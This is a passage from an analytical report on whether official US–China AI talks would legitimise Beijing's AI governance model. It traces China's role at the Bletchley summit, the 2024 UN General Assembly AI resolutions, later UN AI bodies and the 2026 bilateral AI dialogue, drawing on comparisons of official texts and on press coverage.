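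Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that Bessent also criticised Sanders for inviting foreigners to tell the United States how to regulate AI. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. About two weeks later he announced official talks with China. The two positions are compatible if his complaint was about who sets the rules, since a government can negotiate with a rival without taking its advice on domestic law. But it is hard to believe he thought meeting Chinese officials was itself a serious mistake.

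Wong and Fedasiuk warn that Beijing stands to gain "diplomatic and reputational payoffs" in the rest of the world, even if its part in global AI governance has been more show than substance. But they want Washington to respond by participating more, competing in the multilateral bodies it has avoided and looking for common ground with countries such as Japan, Singapore and India. On their account, Beijing benefits when the United States stays away. They raised no objection to the new US–China dialogue in their article, which appeared two days after China confirmed it.

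### Sceptics with other reasons

McGuire is among the most prominent sceptics of the talks, and his case is about power and trust. He thinks China is unlikely to accept limits that would stop it from closing an eight-month gap with American AI, that Washington could not verify an agreement, and that Beijing would probably break it. He draws a comparison with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban only after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both. He says China's leaders have had no such experience.

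McGuire proposes tightening export controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months, when Beijing might want limits on American AI badly enough to negotiate seriously. In the meantime he would accept a dialogue that dealt only with safety and excluded export controls, which he thinks could build relationships for later negotiations. He is therefore willing to give China the standing that comes with a regular government dialogue, and he never mentions the effect on China's reputation.

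The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls dialogue "welcome news" but objects to binding limits. Its *AI Dialogue with China* (2026) bases that objection on two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, but Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built freely, while the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly built a huge weapons programme. The institute expects cheating on AI to be at least as hard to detect, because inspectors cannot measure a model's abilities as they could a ship's tonnage. It recommends crisis channels and voluntary norms instead of binding limits.

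This advice conflicts with the legitimacy objection. Talks without commitments would still show China meeting the United States as an equal, without requiring anything of it. A critic worried mainly about improving Beijing's reputation would have reason to prefer a binding agreement, which would at least require something of China in return.

Members of Congress have mostly worried about technology and trust. Semafor asked three senators about the talks in May. Andy Kim, a Democrat, was open to them, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported them. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, was wary because he doubted China was trustworthy and expected it to steal intellectual property. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, answered a question about the talks by arguing against selling China chips, The Star reported. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, warned before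 the Beijing summit against giving "away the store in negotiations in exchange for fig leaves" (NOTUS's *Bipartisan Senators Push Tough China Stance Before Trump-Xi Summit*).

The pattern was similar before Xi's September visit to Washington. The Republican chair of the House committee on China warned Trump against concessions and called for tighter technology restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026). The same day, a group of House Democrats publicly called for AI diplomacy with China, in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

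This emphasis is not new. After Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks, critics told The Washington Times (2023) that Beijing could not be trusted to keep its word. The former British prime minister Liz Truss had already written to her successor to oppose China's invitation to Bletchley. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) listed possible harms from unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, but did not include a better reputation for the Chinese government among them. The paper's concerns were that participants might become more interested in building powerful AI than in making it safe, pass on technical secrets, or damage their own credibility at home by appearing to deal improperly with an adversary.

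The pure legitimacy objection therefore seems rare, at least in public debate in English. None of these officials, legislators, analysts and rights advocates argued that Washington should refuse official AI talks because they would make China's rules look acceptable. Some of the politicians' comments were brief, and others may make the argument in private. Critics who worry about legitimacy may also choose other arguments, because a warning about chips wins support in Congress more easily than one about prestige.

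## How did Beijing use its seat at the Bletchley summit?

Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit. They discussed "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Britain's decision to invite China caused a public argument. That argument and the Chinese messaging around the summit give some evidence on whether Beijing wants recognition and whether such meetings supply it, which are the first two steps of the legitimacy objection.

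### The dispute over the invitation

Some months earlier GovAI, a British research organisation, had gathered a small group of experts to discuss what the summit should achieve. Garfinkel and Heim report in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that several of them saw a brief chance to bring China into global AI governance. They thought the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, would leave China out by default, and the United Nations might struggle to make progress. In their view, China's AI policy also still had some "plasticity", which it would lose as Beijing wrote its own regulations, and Beijing would be more likely to adopt an international framework that it felt it had helped to write.

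That last argument treats standing as a way to get something from Beijing, whereas a critic of the talks would see it as a harm. The workshop identified only practical drawbacks, namely that other summit participants might lose enthusiasm, that disagreements might make the summit less productive, and that people might not speak freely with Chinese officials in the room. One attendee opposed the invitation for reasons like these. Neither the workshop's list nor Guest, Aird and Heide's list of harms from unofficial dialogues included a better reputation for Beijing or its rules. The two lists are not independent, though, since Fynn Heide also took part in the workshop.

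The British government hesitated over inviting China, suggesting first that only "like-minded" governments would come, then that China might attend in some limited capacity. In September, six weeks before the summit, Beijing's main English-language newspaper, China Daily, demanded that China be treated as a full participant. Its article *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) called it "ludicrous" that a Chinese delegation should wait for others to decide, given China's "leading role in the sector". The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation that month, soon after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which the researcher denied. According to HuffPost UK, Cleverly justified the invitation by saying that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks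 while excluding one of the leading nations in the technology.

A week before the summit, former prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation. In a letter quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she accused Beijing of using technology to oppress millions of people and of seeing AI as "a means of state control". She said no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything it agreed at such a summit. She also pointed to Britain's 2020 decision to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks, according to Telecoms.com's *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023).

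In the passages the press quoted, she argued that China was hostile and would break its word. Her complaint about state control is a judgement on China's governance model, and she could easily have gone on to argue that a seat at Bletchley would make state control look normal. The quoted passages do not include that legitimacy objection.

Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all of the "leading AI powers" (UK Government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). This gave China standing before its delegation arrived, but it did not validate China's model of AI governance, because Sunak's reason would have applied to any country with an AI industry of that size, whatever its laws.

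### A partial seat

On the first day Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared the opening stage with US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, and China signed the summit's joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. It is less clear whether China took part on the second day, when Sunak chaired a smaller meeting for "like-minded" governments. Britain did not list China among the participants, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. But his ministry said the next day that he had been there, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). A British spokesperson declined to say which countries took part.

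Horsfall's opinion article in the South China Morning Post, *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, says that Chinese officials attended both days but were not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks. Liang (2023), however, writes in *Rules or barriers?* that Britain invited China only to the first day. Liang's article appeared in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, yet it conflicts with a Chinese ministry's account. Perhaps Wu attended a closed session that the hosts preferred not to advertise, and Liang knew only the public programme.

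China did not back the second day's agreement on testing AI models, and Wu's ministry would not tell Reuters why. Britain had sought China's consent to a general statement about risk, but the governments that went on to discuss testing did so without China's agreement. The choice of delegate further limited China's part in the summit. *Central Financial Work Conference + US-China military communications + AI summit*, by MERICS, a German think tank on China, points out that the science ministry does not handle model testing, certification or algorithm auditing.

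### What Chinese media and officials said

The boldest claims came from Global Times, a tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper. In *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), published the day before the summit opened, Shen Yi of Fudan University said that the summit would suffer a huge blow, and might lose all its significance, if China stayed away. The article also cited a count of at least 130 large language models in China, 40% of the world total. Like Sunak's speech, it based China's claim to standing on the size of its industry.

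Global Times' editorial the next day, *Do not interpret China's participation in global AI safety summit narrowly* (2023), went a little further. It argued that China's decision to come despite "narrow-minded attitudes" in Britain demonstrated its openness and its "responsible approach to the well-being of all humanity". Calling a government responsible praises its conduct, so this comes closer to validation, but the editorial praised China for attending the summit, not for how it regulates chatbots.

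Some of this coverage reverses the legitimacy objection, which supposes that the host of a meeting lends respectability to China. Shen thought the summit needed China in order to matter. Bosu (2023) agreed in *China's presence glorifies the AI Safety Summit 2023*, a column for the state broadcaster CGTN that dismissed Truss's letter as typical of an anti-Chinese culture in the West. Beijing's media often insist on China's importance, which supports the view that Beijing wants recognition, since a government sure of its importance would probably not need them to.

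Coverage for readers in China was slightly different. Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明* ("The first global AI statement"), on the tabloid's Chinese-language sister site, quoted British media calling the declaration a rare show of global unity. It then described the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier, as the "Chinese solution" for governing AI. A hurried reader could have concluded that the British media were praising the Chinese solution. Placing the two side by side was the closest the coverage came to claiming validation.

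Chinese officials were more restrained. Wu used his speech to present Xi's initiative and ask for a greater say for developing countries (Gale and Xing, 2023, *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*, China Daily). He also called for AI to be available on open-source terms and said that countries of every size had an equal right to develop it. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security told Henshall and Gordon (2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*) that he took the remark about equal rights as a reference to American limits on chip exports. Washington had tightened those limits on 17 October.

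Chinese officials claimed two roles for China that do not fit together very well. China came to Bletchley "as a developing country", according to CGTN's *Chinese vice science minister leads delegation to AI Summit in UK* (2023). Ten days after the summit opened, Zheng Zeguang, the Chinese ambassador in London, wrote in The Times that China was setting out its vision "as an advanced AI power" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article*, 2023). The first role lets Beijing speak for poorer countries, while the second entitles it to sit with the Americans.

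China's rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures, had been in force for eleven weeks when Wu spoke. Bletchley was an obvious place to seek foreign approval for them if Beijing wanted it, but neither Xinhua nor China Daily reported Wu mentioning them, and Zheng left them out of his article. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), the delegation did ask all countries to attach "equal importance to development and security", a principle that also appears in Article 3 of the Interim Measures. This was a small bid for validation, though the phrase is so general that a government could accept it without learning anything about Chinese censorship.

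Beijing also did not treat the summit as a major diplomatic event. The Foreign Ministry held its regular briefing the day after China signed the declaration, and its record of the briefing, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on November 2, 2023* (2023), does not mention the summit. Three Chinese outlets asked questions, all on other subjects: the state broadcaster about the UN Security Council, Beijing Daily about economic growth, and Global Times about wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant.

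The most favourable comments on Chinese regulation came from commentators outside China. Horsfall noted that China had moved faster on AI rules than the United States, the EU or Britain. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), from the London think tank Chatham House, listed China's detailed regulations among the reasons for involving it. Both seemed to treat experience in making rules as a qualification for taking part, and neither discussed the censorship in China's rules in those passages. The summit gave them an occasion for this mild validation, but saying that a government regulates quickly falls well short of endorsing its rules.

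### Which Chinese phrases entered the declaration?

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing conference on Chinese-backed infrastructure abroad. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented it as a source of "blueprints" for international rule-making in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Beijing sent it to the United Nations five days later, so it already had a wider audience than Bletchley could offer.

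The table compares the full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) with *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023).

| Chinese initiative | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|
| "People-centered" AI, developed "for good" | Present, as "human-centric" AI used "for good" |
| Help for developing countries to close the AI gap | Present |
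| AI that always remains under human control | Partly present, as "human oversight" and concern about "issues of control" |
| Management of AI by tier and category of risk | Partly present, as optional "classifications and categorisations of risk" |
| Full respect for differences in national policy | Partly present, as approaches that "may differ based on national circumstances" |
| More voice for developing countries in AI governance | Absent |
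| Equal emphasis on development and security | Absent |
| Respect for national sovereignty | Absent |
| Open-source release of AI | Absent |
| Opposition to "ideological lines" and "exclusive groups" | Absent |
| Opposition to supply-chain barriers and technological monopolies | Absent |
| A new institution to govern AI, discussed within the UN | Absent |

Western governments already held the ideas that appear in both texts. "Human-centric" was a common term in their AI documents, and the EU was then finishing a law that sorts AI systems by risk. The final wording cannot show who asked for what, but it contains nothing that only China would have wanted, and it omits everything aimed at American export controls. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS thought Britain had chosen the lowest common denominator so that governments with very different values could sign.

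Of the initiative's points missing from the declaration, sovereignty matters most to the legitimacy objection. Under the initiative, companies and governments should "strictly abide by" the laws of any country to which they supply AI. An American company in China would therefore have to censor its chatbot, and Washington would have little ground for complaint. Other countries would be expected to accept China's rules within China, which is half of validating them, but not to copy them. The declaration's closest equivalent is its phrase about "national circumstances", which allows approaches to differ without calling any of them acceptable. The phrase was just as useful to London, Washington and Brussels, which also disagreed about regulation.

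At Bletchley, China signed a declaration with language that its own initiative lacks. The declaration mentions human rights three times, while the initiative refers to "the rights and interests of humanity". The declaration also warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The initiative says only that the risks are unpredictable and that terrorists and criminals might misuse AI. The human rights language was probably easy for Beijing to accept. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall and Gordon that China's surveillance at home is in tension with values it has endorsed in many international agreements. The warning about catastrophic harm may have mattered more, since Chinese leaders spoke over the following year about humans losing control of AI. Bletchley may have encouraged them, but Chinese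 scientists were also growing more concerned at the time.

### After Bletchley

On 24 November 2023 officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry briefed foreign journalists in Beijing on Xi's initiative. In *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*, Geopolitechs called such a briefing rare and suspected that agencies now had targets for promoting China's position abroad. Gao Lin, of the Cyberspace Administration, complained about the "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain and asked how countries could govern AI together if they could not develop it together. So the agency that enforces China's chatbot rules was by then doing international publicity, but for Xi's principles and against export controls.

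A year after the summit, Scott Singer wrote in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024) that China's leaders "repeatedly praise" its role in AI governance, but he gave no examples. He urged Britain to work with China on frontier risks, explicitly excluding Chinese rules on socialist values, which he said undermine British commitments to free expression. Chinese media did use China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration as a credential. When France and China issued a joint declaration on AI in May 2024, Global Times reminded readers that China had signed the Bletchley Declaration with more than 20 other countries.

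At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China attended the ministers' session but did not sign their statement. In Paris, in February 2025, it signed a declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign, according to MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China but not UK* (2025). The declaration favoured "open AI models in compliance with countries' frameworks", which is closer to the Chinese initiative than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. France had its own reason to want this wording, since its leading AI company, Mistral, releases open models. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, also defended open source in Paris, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the hosts had dropped the word "safety" from the title.

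Shen predicted in 2023 that China could hold a more influential summit of its own. Beijing has since added a high-level meeting on AI governance to the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, and invited France to it in the May 2024 declaration. At a press conference for the 2026 event, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, cited Xi's initiative, a Chinese action plan that followed it and the Shanghai conference as examples of what China had done for international cooperation on AI, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026).

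## How did Beijing use the United Nations resolutions on AI?

China is one of the United Nations General Assembly's 193 members, so it can take part without an invitation like the one it needed from Britain to attend the Bletchley summit. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, a US-led one on 21 March and a China-led one on 1 July. Each country signed on to the other's draft as a co-sponsor.

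Neither resolution is binding, but the second matters to the legitimacy objection because China proposed it and the United States formally supported it. If American diplomats ever validated China's governance model in writing, they may well have done so in that resolution.

### Washington seeks China's signature

The American ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had worked since December to win China's support for Washington's March resolution on AI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), which called China's agreement a "rare diplomatic victory" for the United States. The negotiations took more than 40 hours, and a senior American official told reporters that the drafters had accepted most of the changes that Russia, China and Cuba suggested. China joined at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

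Washington had spent months seeking China's consent to the US resolution, which gave China standing. The Biden administration also used the resolution's list of sponsors as a credential. In the White House's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan called the resolution "a historic step" and mentioned its more than 120 co-sponsors. Beijing made much the same claim about its own resolution in July.

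### What the two resolutions ask for

The table compares two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024, the American-led *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* and the Chinese-led *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. Capacity-building is the UN's term for the training, money and equipment that help a country develop and use a technology.

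| Subject | American-led text, March | Chinese-led text, July |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that serves the UN's development goals | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
| Main requests | Test AI before release, let outsiders report faults, label AI-generated content, protect privacy, help poorer countries | Share training, research, infrastructure and, "on mutually agreed terms", technology |
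| Human rights | Governments should stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Governments must respect human rights, with no call to stop using any system |
| National differences | Governments have "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches" | Governments act according to "national circumstances and priorities" |
| Business | A "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" | The same phrase |
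| Role of the UN | Helps to build global consensus on safe AI | A central role in "international development cooperation" |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

The American-led resolution is tougher on human rights than the Chinese-led one. It calls on governments to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. A critic could argue that this covers a chatbot trained to refuse help with a peaceful petition. China co-sponsored the resolution anyway, perhaps because nobody can enforce it. Even the Chinese-led resolution goes further on human rights than Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

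Nothing in the Chinese-led text endorses content control. It does not mention social stability, harmful information, chatbot registration or national sovereignty, and its one reference to training data is about including more languages.

A defender of China's rules could quote more from the American-led resolution. It encourages labels that help people "identify information manipulation", and China requires labels on AI-generated content. It also accepts that countries will regulate AI in their own ways, though it ties this to their obligations under international law. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, points out that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules. The note quotes China's ban on chatbot content that incites subversion, but only in a survey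 of laws that governments were writing at the time.

The Chinese-led text could help spread China's rules indirectly. It encourages "policy exchanges" and training courses, and it invites developing countries to use UN help to write their national AI strategies. Chinese officials could use such courses to teach their own approach to regulation, and Michael Caster fears something similar with WAICO. However, they could run the courses without a resolution if other governments wanted to send people. As one follow-up, China and Zambia co-hosted a high-level UN meeting. Its stated aims, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*, were to improve understanding of AI and share its benefits, with no mention of regulation.

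### How Beijing presented the July vote

*China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, described the resolution's adoption as proof of China's "responsible approach and significant leadership in AI development and governance". Leadership in development is a claim to standing, but a responsible approach to governance is closer to a claim of validation, and a reader might take it to cover China's domestic rules, which the resolution never discusses.

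Xinhua also wrote that the resolution "fully embodies the core principles" of Xi's initiative. *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (Li, 2024), in Science and Technology Daily, repeated the claim without "fully". The resolution and the initiative both support helping developing countries and giving them a greater say. But the resolution leaves out the initiative's points on sovereignty, "exclusive groups", equal emphasis on development and security, and a new institution to govern AI. Someone who read only Xinhua's report could think that more than 140 countries had accepted all of Xi's principles.

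The report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, also omits the resolution's clauses on human rights and does not mention the United States. If Beijing had been seeking American approval, Xinhua would have had every reason to publicize it, but it publicized the number of countries instead.

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, was more generous, telling reporters that China was "very appreciative of the positive role" the United States had played and calling the two resolutions complementary, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, an Associated Press report. He also said China hoped to intensify its cooperation with Washington on AI. China Daily reported his thanks too, but described the United States as a "last-minute addition" to the sponsors.

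Fu then used the resolution to criticize the United States, which had just co-sponsored it. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu said these restrictions were inconsistent with the inclusive business environment the resolution called for, and he urged Washington to lift its sanctions. The American-led resolution contains almost the same phrase, so he could have quoted it to make the same complaint. China may have asked for the phrase during the spring negotiations, but the final text doesn't show who did.

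He was less exact about the UN. He told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but the clause in the resolution gives it a central role only in development cooperation. Washington could agree to that much smaller claim without accepting the UN as a regulator of AI.

Western news agencies gave China less credit, though still some. Bloomberg called the resolution "largely symbolic" and important mainly as a move in China's rivalry with the United States. ABC News said the adoption of both resolutions by consensus showed wide support for the two countries' leadership on AI. Razdan, writing in the South China Morning Post, called the vote "a diplomatic win for Beijing". These assessments concern international standing, and none of the three reports treated the vote as approval of how China regulates chatbots.

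Washington also claimed the Chinese-led text as a success. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the US mission to the UN, said it "was negotiated so it would further the vision" behind the March resolution. His claim was reasonable, given how much the two texts share.

### The United States rejects "global governance"

The Assembly's next resolution, on 26 August 2025, set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Spain and Costa Rica, not China, led the negotiations, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. A UN advisory body had recommended something similar a year before.

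The panel has little power. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it has 40 experts, no more than two from any country, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue lasts up to two days, and its subjects include safety, human rights and how well different countries' rules work together. Neither body covers military AI.

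The UN's account of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports no American objection to this text, although the United States cast the only vote against a different resolution that morning.

A month later, on 24 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The UN launched the Dialogue the next day, and the United States did not attend.

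China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, used the same Security Council debate to criticise "unilateralism and protectionism" and "high fences around a small yard", a play on an American phrase for narrow but strict technology controls. China wanted every country to have a seat, so that AI governance would not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". CSIS sees this as an attempt to weaken American leadership and win goodwill while Washington withdraws.

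Most of Ma's message was old. Wu Zhaohui had spoken up for developing countries at Bletchley, and Fu had attacked American restrictions in 2024. But Fu had to share the credit that year with the United States, which had passed its own AI resolution first. Ma could speak for consensus in 2025 because the United States was now the only country objecting to it.

Washington hardened its position in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2; only Paraguay joined it. Its European and Asian allies voted with China and Russia. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said the United States would not give up authority to bodies open to influence from "authoritarian regimes seeking to impose their vision of controlled surveillance societies" (AP, 2026).

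Lovelace's statement, like the legitimacy objection, is about the spread of authoritarian rules, but she was warning about who might control a UN body, while the objection is about how a meeting makes China look. Her warning also fits this panel badly, because the panel has two Chinese members and two American ones and cannot tell any government what to do. Seven months later the same administration set up a bilateral AI dialogue with Beijing, so it evidently did not regard all official talks with China on AI as a mistake.

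Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi on 20 February and said the Global Dialogue was one of the forums spreading fear about AI. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes his warning that measures taken in the name of safety could make "tyrannical control" more likely. His warning somewhat resembles the worry about the double meaning of *anquan*, but he was criticizing international bureaucracy in general, not China.

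Beijing did not need to respond sharply to the American call for a vote at the February meeting, because other countries expressed regret about it. Uruguay did so on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and Mexico did too. China's representative asked the AI panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

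### Geneva, July 2026

The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to remain the "main channel" and described China as a "pioneer" in capacity-building. He said that digital sovereignty meant the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". The summary in *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) does not mention the United States, but most delegates would have understood that he meant it, since Washington was openly promoting American AI systems as the world's standard. Jia also mentioned Xi's initiative and invited delegates to China's AI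 conference later that month.

In Geneva, Jia applied the word "sovereignty" to a customer's freedom to buy Chinese models, whereas in Xi's initiative sovereignty would oblige foreign suppliers to follow China's censorship rules in China. Jia was asking developing countries for their business and goodwill, and he could get both without persuading them to admire the Interim Measures.

The Dialogue may also validate China's model slightly in another way. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposal from the session to connect existing governance schemes so that countries need not choose between incompatible American, Chinese and European rules. Making other systems compatible with China's would treat China's as one acceptable system among several. But the steps Costa Rica suggested were mostly technical, such as shared terms, comparable risk categories and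 common incident reporting. A government could adopt all of them and still reject lists of banned keywords. Chatham House adds that the scheme cannot bind the United States or China.

### What did the American signature add in 2024?

China's AI resolution had enough sponsors to pass without the United States. When China submitted the draft on 25 June 2024, it had 28 sponsors, including Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela but no member of the G7. By 1 July another 115 countries had joined, including every G7 member, according to the UN General Assembly's list of sponsors. That made 143 sponsors, or 142 without the United States, in an Assembly where 97 votes are a majority.

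The late sponsors changed the character of the list and gave Xinhua a much stronger headline than the first 28 names would have. But much of that change came from the other 114 late sponsors, many of which might have signed whatever Washington did. The February 2026 vote suggests this, since America's allies were willing to oppose Washington on AI at the UN. It is weaker evidence about 2024, when those allies found the American president easier to follow. In 2026, 72 members also cast no vote, and a few may have been avoiding a quarrel with Washington, although absences are common in the Assembly.

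The United States did not win any late changes in return for co-sponsoring the resolution. The draft of 25 June has essentially the same wording as the resolution the UN General Assembly adopted six days later. Any American influence came earlier, during the four rounds of consultations that China held. Evans's comment implies that the United States had some influence, and the human rights clauses are a plausible result, though they may just follow the March text.

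Washington could have declined to sponsor the Chinese-led resolution without blocking it, as India did. India is on the UN General Assembly's list of sponsors for the American-led text but not for the Chinese-led one, and the Assembly still adopted both by consensus. The United States would have had to demand a vote to deny Beijing that consensus, as it did in 2026, and it would almost certainly have lost.

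The US signature mattered most in the West. The Associated Press put "with US support" in its headline and presented the two governments as rivals cooperating on AI. The story showed readers that Washington took China seriously as a partner on the subject, which gave China standing. The signature did not validate China's domestic rules, because the resolution contains none of them.

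## What has Beijing said about its AI talks with Washington?

The United States publishes its own account of the bilateral talks and can contradict Beijing's, whereas most of the nearly two hundred governments that Chinese diplomats address at the UN have no account of their own to publish. If Beijing values the talks as American recognition of its AI policy, its statements about them should reflect that.

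### Two texts from September

After Xi's state visit in September 2026, each government published a list of results that included three sentences on AI. The table compares the White House's wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, with the wording of the official Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

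| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | The same, for AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to Berkowitz, the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the US president's favourite term. Beijing gave no sign of having adopted it. None of the eight items on the Chinese list records such an agreement, and the list uses "AI" throughout.

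AI comes seventh on the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and the arrival of two giant pandas at Atlanta's zoo. Beijing might have put it higher if it regarded the dialogue as a great prize. But Xinhua announced the AI agreement in an urgent bulletin, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), more than four hours before it published the full list.

The first item on the list commits both countries to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese officials have since used this phrase to explain the purpose of the AI dialogue, and in doing so claim equal treatment, and therefore standing, for China.

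Kratsios soon extended his objection to global governance to the new talks, writing on X that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Beijing could therefore present the United States as a partner in discussing AI risks, but it would have trouble presenting the talks as a way for the two countries to write rules for everyone else.

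### The Foreign Ministry's answers

On 19 May, Guo Jiakun confirmed the plan for talks and described China and the United States as "two leading AI powers". He said they needed to work together on developing and governing AI so that it would serve human civilisation and the welfare of the international community, Xinhua reported. A month later, his colleague Mao Ning said that AI was "not the exclusive preserve of major powers", according to China Daily. As evidence of China's contribution, she cited Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, the annual World AI Conference and the plan for WAICO, but not China's chatbot rules.

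The two remarks are hard to reconcile because the first places China in a group of two, while the second aligns it with countries that resent such groups. A reporter raised this conflict at the ministry's briefing on 28 September, suggesting that a bilateral dialogue was closer to the American model of AI governance and asking whether China had changed its position.

Guo replied that China had always taken part in global AI governance with a "constructive and responsible attitude" and had "steadily contributed Chinese solutions", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. He called the dialogue an inherent part of a stable relationship between the two countries.

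Guo's phrase "Chinese solutions" is the closest a Chinese official came to claiming validation when discussing the talks. Chinese media have used similar phrases for Xi's initiative, which is mostly about international cooperation, and for the domestic AI Safety Governance Framework, so Guo may have meant either or both. But he was describing China's own record and did not suggest that Washington had accepted any Chinese solution by agreeing to talk.

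Xinhua's English report, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), is blander. It calls China a "solution contributor" and reduces the journalist's question to whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global governance. It omits that the journalist had asked whether China was moving towards the American position.

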